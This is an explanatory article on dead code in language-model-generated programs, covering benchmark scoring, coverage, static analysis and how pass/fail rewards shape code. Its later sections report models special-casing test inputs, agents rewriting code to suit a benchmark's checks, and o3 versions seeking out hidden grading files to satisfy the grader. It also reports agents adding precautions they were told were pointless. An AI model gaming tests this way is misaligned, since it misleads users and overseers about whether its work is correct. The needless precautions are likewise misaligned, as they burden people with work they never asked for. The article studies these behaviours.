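# Dead code in programs written by language models: how it passes tests and how it affects evaluation

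## What dead code is and how generated programs are tested

Dead code is code that a program does not need, such as a branch whose condition is never true or a line that computes a value nothing later uses. Human programmers have always written some, and compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, routinely remove some of it. Language models produce it too, often in programs that pass every test.

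It is hard to say how much dead code language models produce, partly because the term has several definitions, which give different counts for the same program. The usual score for a generated program also depends only on its test results, so lines that don't change those results don't affect the score.

### How a benchmark scores a program

A benchmark for code generation is a set of programming tasks with tests to check the answers. For each task, the model receives a description, often with some existing code, and writes a candidate program. The benchmark runs the candidate against a test suite, a set of small checks that each give the program an input and compare its output with the expected one. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. Most tasks also come with a reference solution written by a human.

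Until about 2021, researchers mostly compared the text of a generated program with that of a reference solution, using similarity measures such as BLEU, which came from machine translation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) objected that a task has many correct programs that look nothing like the reference. They also showed that wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than right ones. They instead measured functional correctness, which counts a program as correct if it passes the tests, and pointed out that human developers judge new code in much the same way. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) still applies this rule, using HumanEval+, which adds about 764 tests to each problem.

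The score that Chen and colleagues reported is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs sampled for a problem passes all its tests. To estimate it, they generated n programs per problem, counted the c programs that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n are all incorrect. With k = 1, the whole expression reduces to c/n. If two programs out of ten pass, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is about 0.78. Codex, the model in that work, solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

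A model's pass rate is normally the share of tasks it solves, but some papers, such as *OpenClassGen* (2025), use the term for the share of tests passed. A program that fails one test in ten scores 90% on the second measure and 0% on the first.

Since 2023, much of the attention has gone to changes in existing software. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, usually a bug report or a feature request, and the model must submit a patch, a set of added and deleted lines that changes the program. The evaluation applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The repair tests failed before the human developers fixed the issue and passed afterwards. The regression tests passed both times and check that the patch breaks nothing else. On average, a task has 120.8 tests, of which 9.1 are repair tests,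 and the developers' own patch adds or removes 32.8 lines in a codebase of about 438,000. The model has no access to these tests while it works, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Under the protocol that *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes, there is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes half the bug, a patch that breaks something else and a failure to produce any valid patch all count the same. Patches that pass also get the same mark whether they are tidy or cluttered. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, a survey from November 2026, gives the same criterion for success, so the rule has stayed the same while scores have risen sharply. The best model in the original SWE-bench experiments solved 1.96% of the tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a later and harder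 benchmark of the same type, leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

A few newer benchmarks grade more than test results. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses a weighted rubric to judge whether a project's maintainers could merge a change. The rubric covers design as well as correctness, and a solution that fails a blocking criterion gets zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the benchmark.

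### A ten-statement example

Suppose a task asks for a function `average(xs)` that returns the mean of a non-empty list of whole numbers, and a model submits the following. The numbers on the right label the ten statements in the body.

```python
def average(xs):
    if len(xs) == 0:         # 1
        return 0             # 2
    total = sum(xs)          # 3
    n = len(xs)              # 4
    largest = max(xs)        # 5
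    if n < 0:                # 6
        return None          # 7
    if n > 1000:             # 8
        return total // n    # 9
    return total / n         # 10
```

The test suite checks that the mean of [4] is 4, the mean of [1, 2] is 1.5 and the mean of [2, 4, 9] is 5. All three tests pass, so the task counts as solved.

Every test follows the same path through the function. The list is not empty, so execution skips statement 2 and runs 3, 4 and 5. The conditions in 6 and 8 are both false, so the function returns at statement 10. The tests run seven statements but not 2, 7 or 9, which otherwise have little in common.

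Statement 7 can never run, because a list cannot have a negative length. Statement 2 runs if somebody passes an empty list, which the specification rules out. A careful programmer might still want it there, because an empty list would otherwise crash the function. Statement 9 runs on any list of more than 1,000 numbers, which the specification allows. It is wrong because Python's double slash divides and rounds down. For a list of 1,000 ones and 1,000 twos, the function returns 1 instead of 1.5.

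Faults of this last sort do get through real benchmarks. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the test suites of SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 expert-checked tasks from SWE-bench, partly by adding tests for code that the old ones never ran. It then retested patches from the 30 top-ranked coding agents (language models that edit files and run commands over many steps). Of the patches that had previously passed, 19.78% failed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. Engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro tasks for OpenAI picked tests that check too little of the requested feature as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. An automated review put that figure at 4.1%.

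### Four kinds of dead code

Four definitions of dead code are in use. Depending on the definition, `average(xs)` has from one to seven dead statements.

| Kind | Definition | Statements in `average(xs)` | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable code | code that no input can cause to run | 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Unused computation | code that runs but whose result nothing uses | 5 | 1 of 10 |
| Unexecuted code | code that a given set of tests does not run, though some other input might | 2, 7, 9 | 3 of 10 |
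| Removable code | code that one can delete with every given test still passing | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7 of 10 |

The last count is much larger because passing the three tests requires only `total`, `n` and the final return. The conditions in statements 1, 6 and 8 run on every test, and the program uses their results to choose its path, so none of the other three definitions covers them. But one can delete each of them, along with the statement it guards, without making any test fail. Deleting 8 and 9 repairs the function, while deleting 1 and 2 removes a safeguard.

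Two of the four definitions, "unexecuted" and "removable", depend on the tests as well as the program. If a fourth test requires 0 for an empty list, statement 2 is executed, and statements 1 and 2 can no longer be removed, so the number of removable statements falls from seven to five. The unreachable statement and the unused computation stay the same. Which statements are unreachable depends on what counts as an input. If only the inputs that the specification allows count, statement 2 is unreachable too, for a total of two unreachable statements.

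Textbooks and coding standards use the term "dead code" for different kinds of code. MISRA C, a rulebook for C programs in safety-critical systems, distinguishes unreachable code, which cannot run, from dead code, which runs but has no effect on what the program does. AdaCore's *Detecting Unreachable Code and Dead Code* notes that this departs from the traditional vocabulary, in which code that cannot run is "dead" and code that runs to no effect is "useless". Both usages appear in current documentation. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 Rule 2.2* defines dead code as a reachable operation whose removal does not affect the program's behaviour. MITRE D3FEND's *Dead Code Elimination*, an entry in a catalogue of computer-security defences, defines it as unreachable code, such as code under a condition that is never true. Statement 7 is dead only under MITRE's definition, and statement 5 only under MISRA's.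 Statement 6 is also dead under MISRA's definition, because its comparison runs every time and can never change anything.

Others use the term for both. *Dead Code Elimination* (Pai, 2024), a set of lecture slides for a university compilers course, divides dead code into useless operations and unreachable code. MathWorks' *CERT C* documents a coding recommendation against code that "has no effect or is never executed", but its checker reports unreachable code and dead code separately. Statement 5 assigns a value that the program never uses, which MITRE D3FEND's *Assignment to Variable without Use* calls a dead store.

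A compiler is much more cautious about removing useless operations than deletion under test is. In the procedure Pai describes, the compiler first marks every operation with a direct, visible effect, such as computing a return value or writing output. It then marks the operations that supply their inputs, and every condition that decides whether a marked operation runs. It repeats this until it finds nothing new to mark, then removes everything unmarked. In `average(xs)`, it marks the four return statements first, then `total`, `n` and the three conditions, which leaves only statement 5 to remove. Statement 7 stays because it would affect the result if it ran, and showing that it cannot run takes a separate analysis.

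Even removing statement 5 can change the program's behavior. Python can add complex numbers but cannot rank them, so if the input is a list of several complex numbers (well outside the specification), computing the unused maximum crashes a call that would otherwise succeed.

### Coverage and static analysis

Coverage is the usual measure of how much of a program its tests execute. Coverage.py, a tool for Python, records which lines run, examines the source to find which lines could have run, and compares the two. Line coverage is the share of lines that ran. For `average(xs)`, written with one statement per line and not counting the `def` line, it is 7 out of 10, or 70%.

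Branch coverage is the share of condition outcomes that the tests produced. OpenClover's *branch coverage* entry describes the check as whether each condition came out both true and false. `average(xs)` has three conditions and so six outcomes, and the tests produced only the three false ones, so its branch coverage is 50%. Line coverage can be complete when branch coverage is not, even in a tiny program. Coverage.py's *Branch coverage measurement* gives an example in which the only test makes an `if` condition true, so every line runs but the jump past the guarded line never happens. When branch measurement is on, the tool's overall percentage combines lines and branch destinations, which for `average(xs)` would give 10 out of 16, or 62.5%.

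Full coverage of this function is impossible. No test can run statement 7 or make the condition in statement 6 true, so tests can cover at most 9 of the 10 lines and 5 of the 6 outcomes. Uncovered code can therefore include both code that cannot run and code that the tests never tried to run. AdaCore warns against assuming that uncovered code is dead, since the tests may be incomplete. Such gaps are common even when the tests come from a program built to maximise coverage. On the 300 human-written classes used for evaluation in *OpenClassGen*, automatically generated tests reached an average branch coverage of 58%.

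Coverage also does not measure whether a line is correct or useful. Statement 5 counts as covered although nothing uses its result. A test with a list of 1,001 sevens would execute the faulty statement 9 and still pass, because 7,007 divided by 1,001 is exactly 7 and there is nothing to round.

Static analysis inspects a program's text and structure without running it, and it picks out a different set of statements. *DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Vulture, an open-source analyser for Python, detects unused functions, imports and variables, but recognises unreachable code only after a return statement or behind a condition simple enough to evaluate directly. On that description, Vulture would report `largest` in statement 5 but miss statement 7, because ruling out a negative `n` depends on the fact that `n` is a length. The paper gives a similar example, a function that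 appends fixed text to a string and then checks whether the string is empty.

Better analysers can catch more such cases, but none can catch them all. Whether a given statement can ever run is undecidable in general, for the same reason that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Coverage tools and analysers of this kind also don't use the task description, so somebody still has to read it to see that statement 2 guards against an input the task excludes, while statement 9 mishandles an input the task allows.

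## Why models write code that never runs and why pass/fail tests leave it in

A model may write dead code because it copies habits from its training data, because later lines make an earlier check redundant, because it guards against inputs that the task rules out, or because somebody told it to be careful. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. A score based on test outputs gives no reason to remove dead code and sometimes gives a reason to add more.

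### Imitation of training code

Models learn to program largely from code that people wrote, some of it dead, so imitation is a plausible cause. This is hard to confirm because many developers don't disclose their training data. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Generation and Training*, reviewed 114 papers and grouped the reported links between faults in training data and faults in generated code into 12 families. None of the 12 is about dead code, though a few are closely related.

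The evidence linking faults in the output to the training data also varies in strength. Some researchers changed only the training data and measured the effect on the output, which is evidence of a cause. Others found the same fault in the data and the output, which is a correlation. Still others found the fault only in the output and suggested the data as an explanation. The table sorts the 12 families by the strongest evidence that He and colleagues describe for each.

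| Strongest evidence | Faults in the training data |
|---|---|
| Causal: controlled change to the data | incorrect or obsolete code; skewed proportions of languages or tasks; gaps in coverage; answers that do not match their instructions |
| Causal, but only for faults that researchers planted | vulnerable code; inefficient code; leaked benchmark tasks |
| Suggestive: a change that does not isolate the fault | weak error handling; unclear code; duplicates |
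| Correlation or interpretation | poor structure; secret, licensed or harmful content |

The clearest causal evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers removed training samples that failed to compile, while keeping the model's architecture, the amount of training text and the settings the same. The resulting model wrote more correct programs. In another comparison, cleaning up syntax errors in the training data had a small effect, lowering the share of invalid outputs from 7.13% to 6.68%.

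The evidence is weakest for the families closest to dead code. In the only paper on poor structure, researchers counted signs of bad design in generated snippets and proposed uncurated public code as the cause. For duplicates, researchers found that repetitive or truncated answers were associated with clones in the training corpus. In one of two papers on error handling, generated code was at least as robust as human code in 94.2% of the annotated cases, and the researchers suggested that models had picked up styles of input checking. In the other, a model wrote better tests after researchers removed empty exception handlers from its training data, but they had also cleaned the data in other ways.

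There is good evidence that models reproduce some faults in their training data, and it is reasonable to guess that dead code is one of them. To test this, researchers would have to remove the dead code from a corpus, train one model on the original and another on the cleaned version, and compare how much dead code the two models write. Most research has focused on other problems. Of the 101 links that He and colleagues counted across individual papers, 61 concern correctness and six concern robustness, maintainability or understandability.

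### Checks that later text makes redundant

A language model writes a program from top to bottom, a few characters at a time, so it commits to the early lines before the later ones exist. Here is a short version of the averaging function from the previous section:

```python
def average(xs):
    if len(xs) == 0:
        return 0
    return sum(xs) / max(len(xs), 1)
```

The check at the top was useful when the model wrote it, but the last line also handles the empty list, by dividing zero by one, so the check no longer changes any result. It is removable code even if a test covers the empty list. Deleting the `max` instead would also work, but deleting both would bring back the crash. Unused computation can appear in the same way, when a model computes a value for one method and then finishes the function with another.

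This explanation is plausible given how models generate text, but it has not been tested. It should matter less for models that plan at length before writing and for coding agents, which can go back and delete lines. However, agents can leave behind code from abandoned attempts.

### Guards against excluded inputs

Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, complained in a widely shared October post that models had become "mortally terrified of exceptions", the errors that stop a program unless some code catches them. He blamed reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and a reward reinforces what worked. This is an experienced programmer's conjecture, unsupported by measurements.

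Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 200 pairs of tasks from 50 open-source projects for *ParanoiaEval*. The two tasks in a pair differ in a single fact that determines whether a precaution is needed, for example that calls to a function never overlap, or that the type system already excludes invalid input. The fact is always stated as a description of the situation, never as an order such as "do not add checks". Eight models, working as coding agents, attempted each task three times, for a total of 9,600 runs.

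Agents took the precaution in 48.4% of runs on average when the deciding fact was absent, and in 24.2% when the fact was present and made the precaution pointless. The rate varied from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. The cases in each pair differ only in whether the fact is present, so the fact must have caused the drop. These models therefore do use such evidence, but only about half as much as they should.

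Those figures cover much more than dead code, including backups, repeated test runs and requests to reconfirm a decision. The category closest to dead code is risks that cannot occur, where a guard or fallback is unnecessary. In that category, the fact lowered the rate much less, from 39.2% to 30.2%. Some of the precautions counted there leave no code behind, so 30.2% is not the share of programs with an unneeded guard. The result does suggest that agents often keep protecting a program from a failure after reading that the failure is impossible.

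Models can also write too few checks. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, had three models write 450 Python scripts for construction-safety calculations, from prompts in the style of safety managers, construction foremen and construction workers. Only 16% of the scripts contained error handling. The models were small or old by late 2026 standards (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and each wrote its scripts in a single pass, without a repository to inspect. Whether a model adds too many checks evidently depends on the model and the setting.

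### Instructions to be defensive

Guards can also result directly from an instruction in the prompt, such as "handle every possible error." A model that follows this instruction will write branches for hypothetical inputs, some of which may never occur.

Developers also give the opposite instruction. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to over-engineer, and includes a sample prompt with an instruction not to add error handling or validation "for scenarios that can't happen". Anthropic doesn't report how often the models over-engineer or how well the prompt works.

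Another part of ParanoiaEval provides the best evidence that prompt wording matters. When a task stated how much checking to do, such as the number of repetitions or the scope of testing, agents exceeded that amount in 26.4% of runs, compared with 78.5% when the task left the amount open. The prompt had a large causal effect on how long agents kept verifying, but this effect may not carry over to the guards they write into a program.

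### Equal outputs, equal scores

Whatever put the code there, test results cannot count against it if the tests never run it. Take two deterministic programs, A and B, that differ only in code that no test executes. On every test they go through the same statements with the same values, so they produce the same output. If the test inputs are $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and $S$ is any score that depends only on the outputs, then

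$$A(x_i) = B(x_i) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{so} \quad S(A) = S(B).$$

A ranking or reward based only on $S$ cannot rate the cleaner program above the other. This is true whether the tests are scored by strict pass or fail, by the share passed, or with different weights.

In the ten-statement version of `average(xs)`, statement 2 could return 17 instead of 0 for an empty list without changing the score. Fixing the rounding bug in statement 9 would not raise the score either, so pass/fail tests can leave bugs in place as well as unnecessary code.

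Dead code leaves a program's test score unchanged under three conditions. The program must be deterministic, since one that uses random numbers can score differently on two runs of the same code. The dead code must still be valid, because Python won't run a file with a syntax error anywhere in it. And the score must not depend on reading the source, which excludes benchmarks with a design rubric, such as Cognition's FrontierCode.

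Unused computation needs separate treatment because it runs, so it can crash or take time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a sample reward function that returns 1 if the test run succeeds and 0 if it fails or takes longer than three seconds. A pointless calculation that pushes a program over the limit reduces the reward to 0, but one that takes a millisecond doesn't affect it. Removable code needs no argument, because by definition every given test still passes without it.

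In ParanoiaEval, 92.7% of the runs in which an agent took a needless precaution passed the tests, compared with an average of about 94% for all runs with the same deciding facts. The test results alone would therefore have given almost no sign of which runs contained the extra work.

### What a pass/fail reward reinforces

In reinforcement learning for code, a model writes several programs for the same task, tests score them, and training makes the text of the better-scoring programs more likely. The reward is usually binary. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes it as whether the program passes all test cases. Some developers use the share of tests passed instead, because every program may fail on a hard problem, and the model then learns nothing from a binary reward. Both rewards depend only on the program's outputs, so each is the same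 for A and B.

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each program's reward with the others in its group. In its basic form, the advantage of program $i$ is

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

and it applies to the program's whole text. Suppose that three programs out of six pass. The passing ones each get an advantage of +1 and the failing ones −1. An unreachable branch in a passing program becomes more likely along with everything around it, and the same branch in a failing program becomes less likely. If such branches are equally common in both groups, the two effects cancel on average. If all six programs pass, all the advantages are zero, however cluttered some of the programs may be.

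Training on pass/fail tests does not systematically favor or discourage code that leaves the pass rate unchanged. The frequency of such code can still drift by chance, or rise because the code tends to accompany something useful, for instance if more careful solutions to a task also contain a larger number of unnecessary checks.

Guards are a different matter, because a hidden test might reach them. Let $h$ be the chance that the hidden tests include an input the guard catches. Given such an input, let $g$ be the chance that the guard turns a failure into a pass, and $l$ the chance that it turns a pass into a failure. The guard then changes the expected pass/fail reward by

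$$h\,(g - l).$$

As a made-up example, if $h$ is 2%, $g$ is 50% and $l$ is 5%, adding the guard raises the chance of passing by 0.9 percentage points. If the guard is unreachable, $h$ is zero and the guard has no effect. A guard lowers the chance of passing only in particular cases, such as when a test expects an error and the guard returns a default value, or when the guard wrongly rejects valid input.

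A model usually can't be sure which inputs the hidden tests contain. A general habit of adding guards can therefore raise its reward through the few guards that a test reaches, while the rest don't lower it. So a reward that is unaffected by unreachable code could still lead to more of it. This is an inference from the incentives, which depend on the tests. Training tasks with many tests for the correct error would make $l$ larger and could reverse the effect.

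There is some indirect evidence that models learn to write what they think a grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, for example, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred code that catches errors and returns a fallback, while users preferred code that fails at once. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then compared the code the two copies wrote, and repeated this at several points in the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model, using versions without safety training.

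As that training progressed, the code's style increasingly followed what the grader supposedly wanted. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or against EU law, the gap changed comparatively little over the run. But the trend is an average over 14 coding evaluations and three style choices, only one of which is error handling (the others are how to build lists and which quotation marks to use). The experiment makes it more credible that a model would add guards if it came to expect a reward for them, but because the beliefs were planted, it doesn't show whether real training rewards them.

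### Length penalties and quality rewards

The equal-score argument stops applying as soon as the reward includes something besides outputs. The simplest addition is a penalty on length. If a program loses $\lambda$ points per token (a word or part of a word), then of two passing programs the shorter one wins. A guard of $k$ tokens is worth adding only if

$$h\,(g - l) > \lambda k.$$

With the numbers above and a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a ten-token guard gains 0.009 and loses 0.001 to the penalty, so it stays. An unreachable guard of the same length gains nothing and still loses 0.001. The penalty therefore discourages dead code, but it also discourages comments, clear names and any safeguard the tests don't reach. If it applies to the whole response, including thousands of tokens of reasoning, ten tokens in the program will barely change the total penalty.

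Several known biases in training favour longer text. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites one finding that reward gains in training on human preferences came largely from longer responses, and another that GRPO artificially lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. Both findings are about responses in general. As far as Kadam knows, nobody has directly measured whether longer reasoning also leads to longer programs.

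A reward can target redundancy more precisely if each part's contribution can be measured. *MIST-RL* (2026) does this for test writing, a related task. It gives a negative reward to any test that runs properly but adds nothing to the earlier tests, and the penalty grows exponentially as the sequence of tests gets longer. The equivalent for a program would be to delete each statement in turn and rerun the tests. This would penalise dead code, but it would also penalise the check for an empty list in `average(xs)` if no test includes an empty list.

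In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with a richer reward than pass/fail. A correct patch earns 3 points, and further terms score how well the agent's own tests catch faulty patches, where it edits, and whether it reproduces the bug first. The weights rank every correct patch above every incorrect one, so only the further terms separate correct patches from each other. None of these terms measures unneeded code, so two correct patches that score equally on them tie even if only one contains unneeded code.

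After an earlier stage of the same training, the agent did submit smaller patches on every benchmark in the comparison. In that stage it learned from recorded runs, and the training gave more weight to runs with fewer steps. The weighting also favoured wider exploration and better repairs, so it is not clear which part of it made the patches smaller, or whether the lines the agent no longer wrote were dead code.

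Rewarding models for code quality also causes problems, because they learn to satisfy the measure. A function that does nothing, for example, has no dead code and no complexity. Kadam found cases where models trained on a single automatic quality signal wrote trivial code, and others where a fix satisfied a static analyser but not human reviewers.

Kadam also compared methods using equal amounts of compute. The baseline sampled several programs and chose the best with a ranking that took an analyser's warnings into account. One alternative fed the warnings back to the model for revision, and another fine-tuned the model. These two methods beat the baseline only on the number of warnings from their own analysers. An AI judge rated the code from the feedback method lower for all four models. For the two strongest models, that method also lowered the pass rate on HumanEval+ by up to 9.94 percentage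 points. On contest problems published after the models' training, however, no method made a clear difference to correctness.

Length and quality terms can therefore separate a clean program from a cluttered one when both pass the tests. But they may favour a program whose only advantage is that it is shorter or triggers fewer warnings.

### How many tests it takes to reach a branch

More tests help with code that some input can reach. Suppose that a share $p$ of inputs reaches a branch and that $n$ tests draw their inputs independently from the same source. Each test misses the branch with probability $1-p$, so all of them miss it with probability

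$$(1-p)^n.$$

| Share of inputs that reach the branch | 10 tests | 100 tests | 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| None (unreachable) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The original HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and a suite of that size would miss a branch that runs on one in a hundred inputs about 93% of the time. HumanEval+ adds about 764 tests per problem, which lowers the chance of missing the branch to below 0.1%. An average SWE-bench task has 120.8 tests, which would miss the branch about 30% of the time. But only 9.1 of those tests check the requested repair, and if only those tests reach the new code, the chance of missing the branch is 91%.

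These are rough guides, because real tests are not independent draws. Programmers choose tests on purpose. Someone who thinks of the empty list will reach its branch with one test, even though empty lists may almost never turn up in ordinary use. But ten tests that differ only slightly may reach little more code than one test would. For `average(xs)`, ten thousand random short lists would not reach the faulty branch, which runs only for lists of more than 1,000 numbers.

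The same arithmetic works in reverse. If $n$ independent tests have all missed a branch, then with 95% confidence the share of inputs that reach it is at most

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Mohsin and colleagues use this bound for a related question, how often a faulty program might still pass a test that has caught every faulty one so far. For a branch that no test has executed, the upper bound on how often it runs is 26% after ten tests, 3% after a hundred and 1% after three hundred. The bound never reaches zero, so such testing can show that a branch is reachable, or that it probably runs rarely, but not that it is unreachable.

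No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether a given statement can run. If a tool could do this, it could also determine whether any program P eventually stops. It would only need to check a new program that runs P, catches any error, and then executes one last statement, because that statement runs exactly when P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

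### Dead code in genetic programming

Selecting programs by their output produced dead code long before language models wrote code. In genetic programming, a computer starts with a population of random programs, scores their outputs, and makes new programs from the best ones by swapping random pieces between them. After some generations, the programs typically start to grow without getting better. Researchers called this growth "bloat" and the code without effect "introns", after the stretches of a gene that do not code for protein.

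Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, studied programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail of food. They compared runs with and without selection by score, and concluded that selection made the programs grow longer. They argue that once improvements become rare, most of the new programs that survive score the same as their parents. Any given behaviour can be produced by many more long programs than short ones, because there are endless ways to pad a program but only a few to shorten it. Random changes among equally good programs therefore tend to make them longer.

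Nordin and Banzhaf (1995), in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, described another advantage of introns, which are pieces of code that have no effect. Swapping pieces at random often breaks a working program, and introns make the swap less likely to hit important code. If ten statements matter, a random cut hits one of them half the time in a program of twenty statements, but only a tenth of the time in a program of a hundred. Dead code therefore helps a program's descendants survive under random swapping, even though it doesn't improve the program's own score.

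Penalising long programs was a common remedy for code growth in genetic programming, with mixed results. Soule and Foster (1998), in *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming*, found that average performance under such a penalty was poor because some populations failed completely, while others did well.

Gradient training does not swap pieces between programs, so introns have no protective role in language models like the one they have in genetic programming. The argument from ties carries over better, because a pass/fail reward gives many programs the same score. But a language model starts from what it learned from human code, which is mostly far less padded than a typical program with the same behaviour, so it does not choose at random among all programs that pass. Genetic programming makes it plausible that selection by output lets dead code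 build up, but we can't use it to estimate how much to expect from a language model.

### Programs that recognise the tests

In the cases so far, the tests run the useful part of the program and miss the rest. A program can also be the other way round:

```python
def average(xs):
    if xs == [4]:
        return 4
    if xs == [1, 2]:
        return 1.5
    if xs == [2, 4, 9]:
        return 5
    return 0
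```

This code passes all three tests but is wrong for almost every other list. Only the last line handles the general case, and the tests never execute it, so they would pass whether or not it was correct. If it were correct, all three special cases could be removed. As written, the program needs only those special cases to pass.

*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, treats conditions that exactly match test inputs as a sign of cheating. It suggests changing such an input slightly to see whether the program still works. Here, changing [4] to [5] would be enough. Another sign is a block that catches every error and replaces it with the type of error a test expects. This block gives the expected answer even when the program fails for an unrelated reason, although it looks like careful error handling.

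Such programs can be subtler than the example. During the development of *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making software faster, a few agents reported speedups far larger than the researchers could verify. One of these agents left the final tests unchanged, but studied how the benchmark checked the program and rewrote the source code to suit those checks.

Recent measurements cover a somewhat broader behaviour than matching test inputs. Højmark and colleagues gave two versions of the o3 model, again without safety training, tasks designed to reveal whether a model acts to satisfy its grader. In 39% to 42% of runs, the final action was aimed at the grader. The models also looked for the grading script or opened it in up to a third of samples. In one example the researchers selected, a model found a hidden grading file that checked for a certain string-parsing pattern, and added that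 pattern to a program that did not need it.

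## What static analysis finds in generated programs

Static analysis doesn't require tests, so researchers can apply it to tens of thousands of programs with little effort. It can find many cases of unreachable code and unused computation, but it can't find unexecuted or removable code.

### How an analyser finds dead code

The analyser builds a control-flow graph, in which each statement is a point with arrows to every statement that could run next. An ordinary statement has one outgoing arrow. A condition has two, one for true and one for false, and a `return` has none. The analyser starts at the first statement, follows the arrows and marks everything it reaches. Any statement left unmarked is unreachable, such as a line directly after a `return`.

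This search reaches all ten statements of `average(xs)`. The graph has an arrow from the condition `n < 0` to statement 7 and does not record that the condition is always false.

Finding unused computation takes a second step. A variable is "live" at some point in the program if a later statement may still read its current value. For each statement $s$, the tool works out which variables are live just before and just after it:

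$$\text{before}(s) = \text{read}(s) \cup \big(\text{after}(s) \setminus \text{written}(s)\big)$$

The set after $s$ combines the "before" sets of all statements that can follow it. The tool therefore works backwards from the returns, and if there are loops, it repeats the calculation until the sets stop changing. In `average(xs)`, statements 9 and 10 both read `total` and `n`, so both variables are live after statement 5. The variable `largest` is not live there, so the value that statement 5 stores in it is never read.

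A simpler tool just lists the names that a program defines and the names it reads, and reports any that appear only in the first list. This also catches `largest`, but it misses the useless first line here:

```python
total = 0
total = sum(xs)
```

Live-variable analysis flags the assignment of zero to `total` because the second line overwrites the zero before anything reads it. A search by name misses this because `total` appears later in the program.

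Conditions that are always true or false need a third step. The simplest rule evaluates conditions made up of fixed values, such as `1 > 2`, and deletes the arrow that execution can never follow. Better tools also carry known values forward, so after `n = 5` they can determine that `n < 0` is false. In `average(xs)`, `n` is the length of an unknown list, so neither method works and the tool has to track the range of values `n` can have. If it has a built-in rule that `len` never returns a negative number, it can give `n` the range from 0 upwards, delete the "true" arrow from statement 6 and report statement 7.

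| Method | Statements it reports in `average(xs)` |
|---|---|
| Following the arrows | none |
| Names that nothing reads | 5 |
| Live variables | 5 |
| Conditions with known values | none |
| Ranges, with a rule about `len` | 7 |

In the DCE-LLM paper, Chen and colleagues collected 62 patterns of unreachable code, most of them hidden behind conditions that are always false, and tested existing tools on them. IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used Java editor with a built-in analyser, recognised 18. It missed a program that rounds a number down and then checks whether the result is larger than the original, and another that sorts a list and then checks whether the first element exceeds the last. PyCharm, Vulture and Java's run-time compiler also missed these two. Detecting either one takes a single fact about a single function, but a general tool would need such facts about thousands of functions.

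In a third pattern, it is hard even to define what should count as dead code. The program asserts that `a` is positive and then checks whether it is negative. The second condition can never be true while assertions are on, but Python lets users turn them off, and in Java they are off by default.

### False alarms and silent cases

Analysers also report code that is in use. If a file contains only `average(xs)`, a tool that searches that file for uses of the name will report the function as unused, even though the test file calls it. The same happens with functions that a library offers to other programs or that a web framework looks up by name. A Python program can also build a function's name while it runs, and a search of the text will not reliably find that use.

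By contrast, an analyser does not report statement 9, the faulty branch for lists of more than 1,000 numbers, because some input could reach it and the program's text does not show whether any test or user ever supplied one. The number of reports therefore depends heavily on the rules and can be higher or lower than the amount of dead code.

### Sonar's count for Java

*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025) counts dead code as a separate category. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler had five models write Java programs for 4,442 assignments, then checked the programs with about 550 default rules from the analyser SonarQube. All three work for Sonar, which sells SonarQube, and they conclude that generated code needs this kind of checking.

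SonarQube sorts its findings into bugs, security vulnerabilities and "code smells", a loose term for code that may work but is harder to maintain. Smells made up 90% to 93% of each model's findings. The category "dead, unused or redundant code" accounted for only 14.83% to 42.74% of the smells, depending on the model, so the total number of smells is a poor measure of dead code.

Those shares are also hard to interpret, because a model's share falls when it produces more smells of other kinds. The last three columns show approximate counts, calculated by multiplying the shares by the published totals.

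| Model | Tests passed | Share of smells | Findings | Per program | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.04% | 14.83% | 988 | 0.22 | 2.7 |
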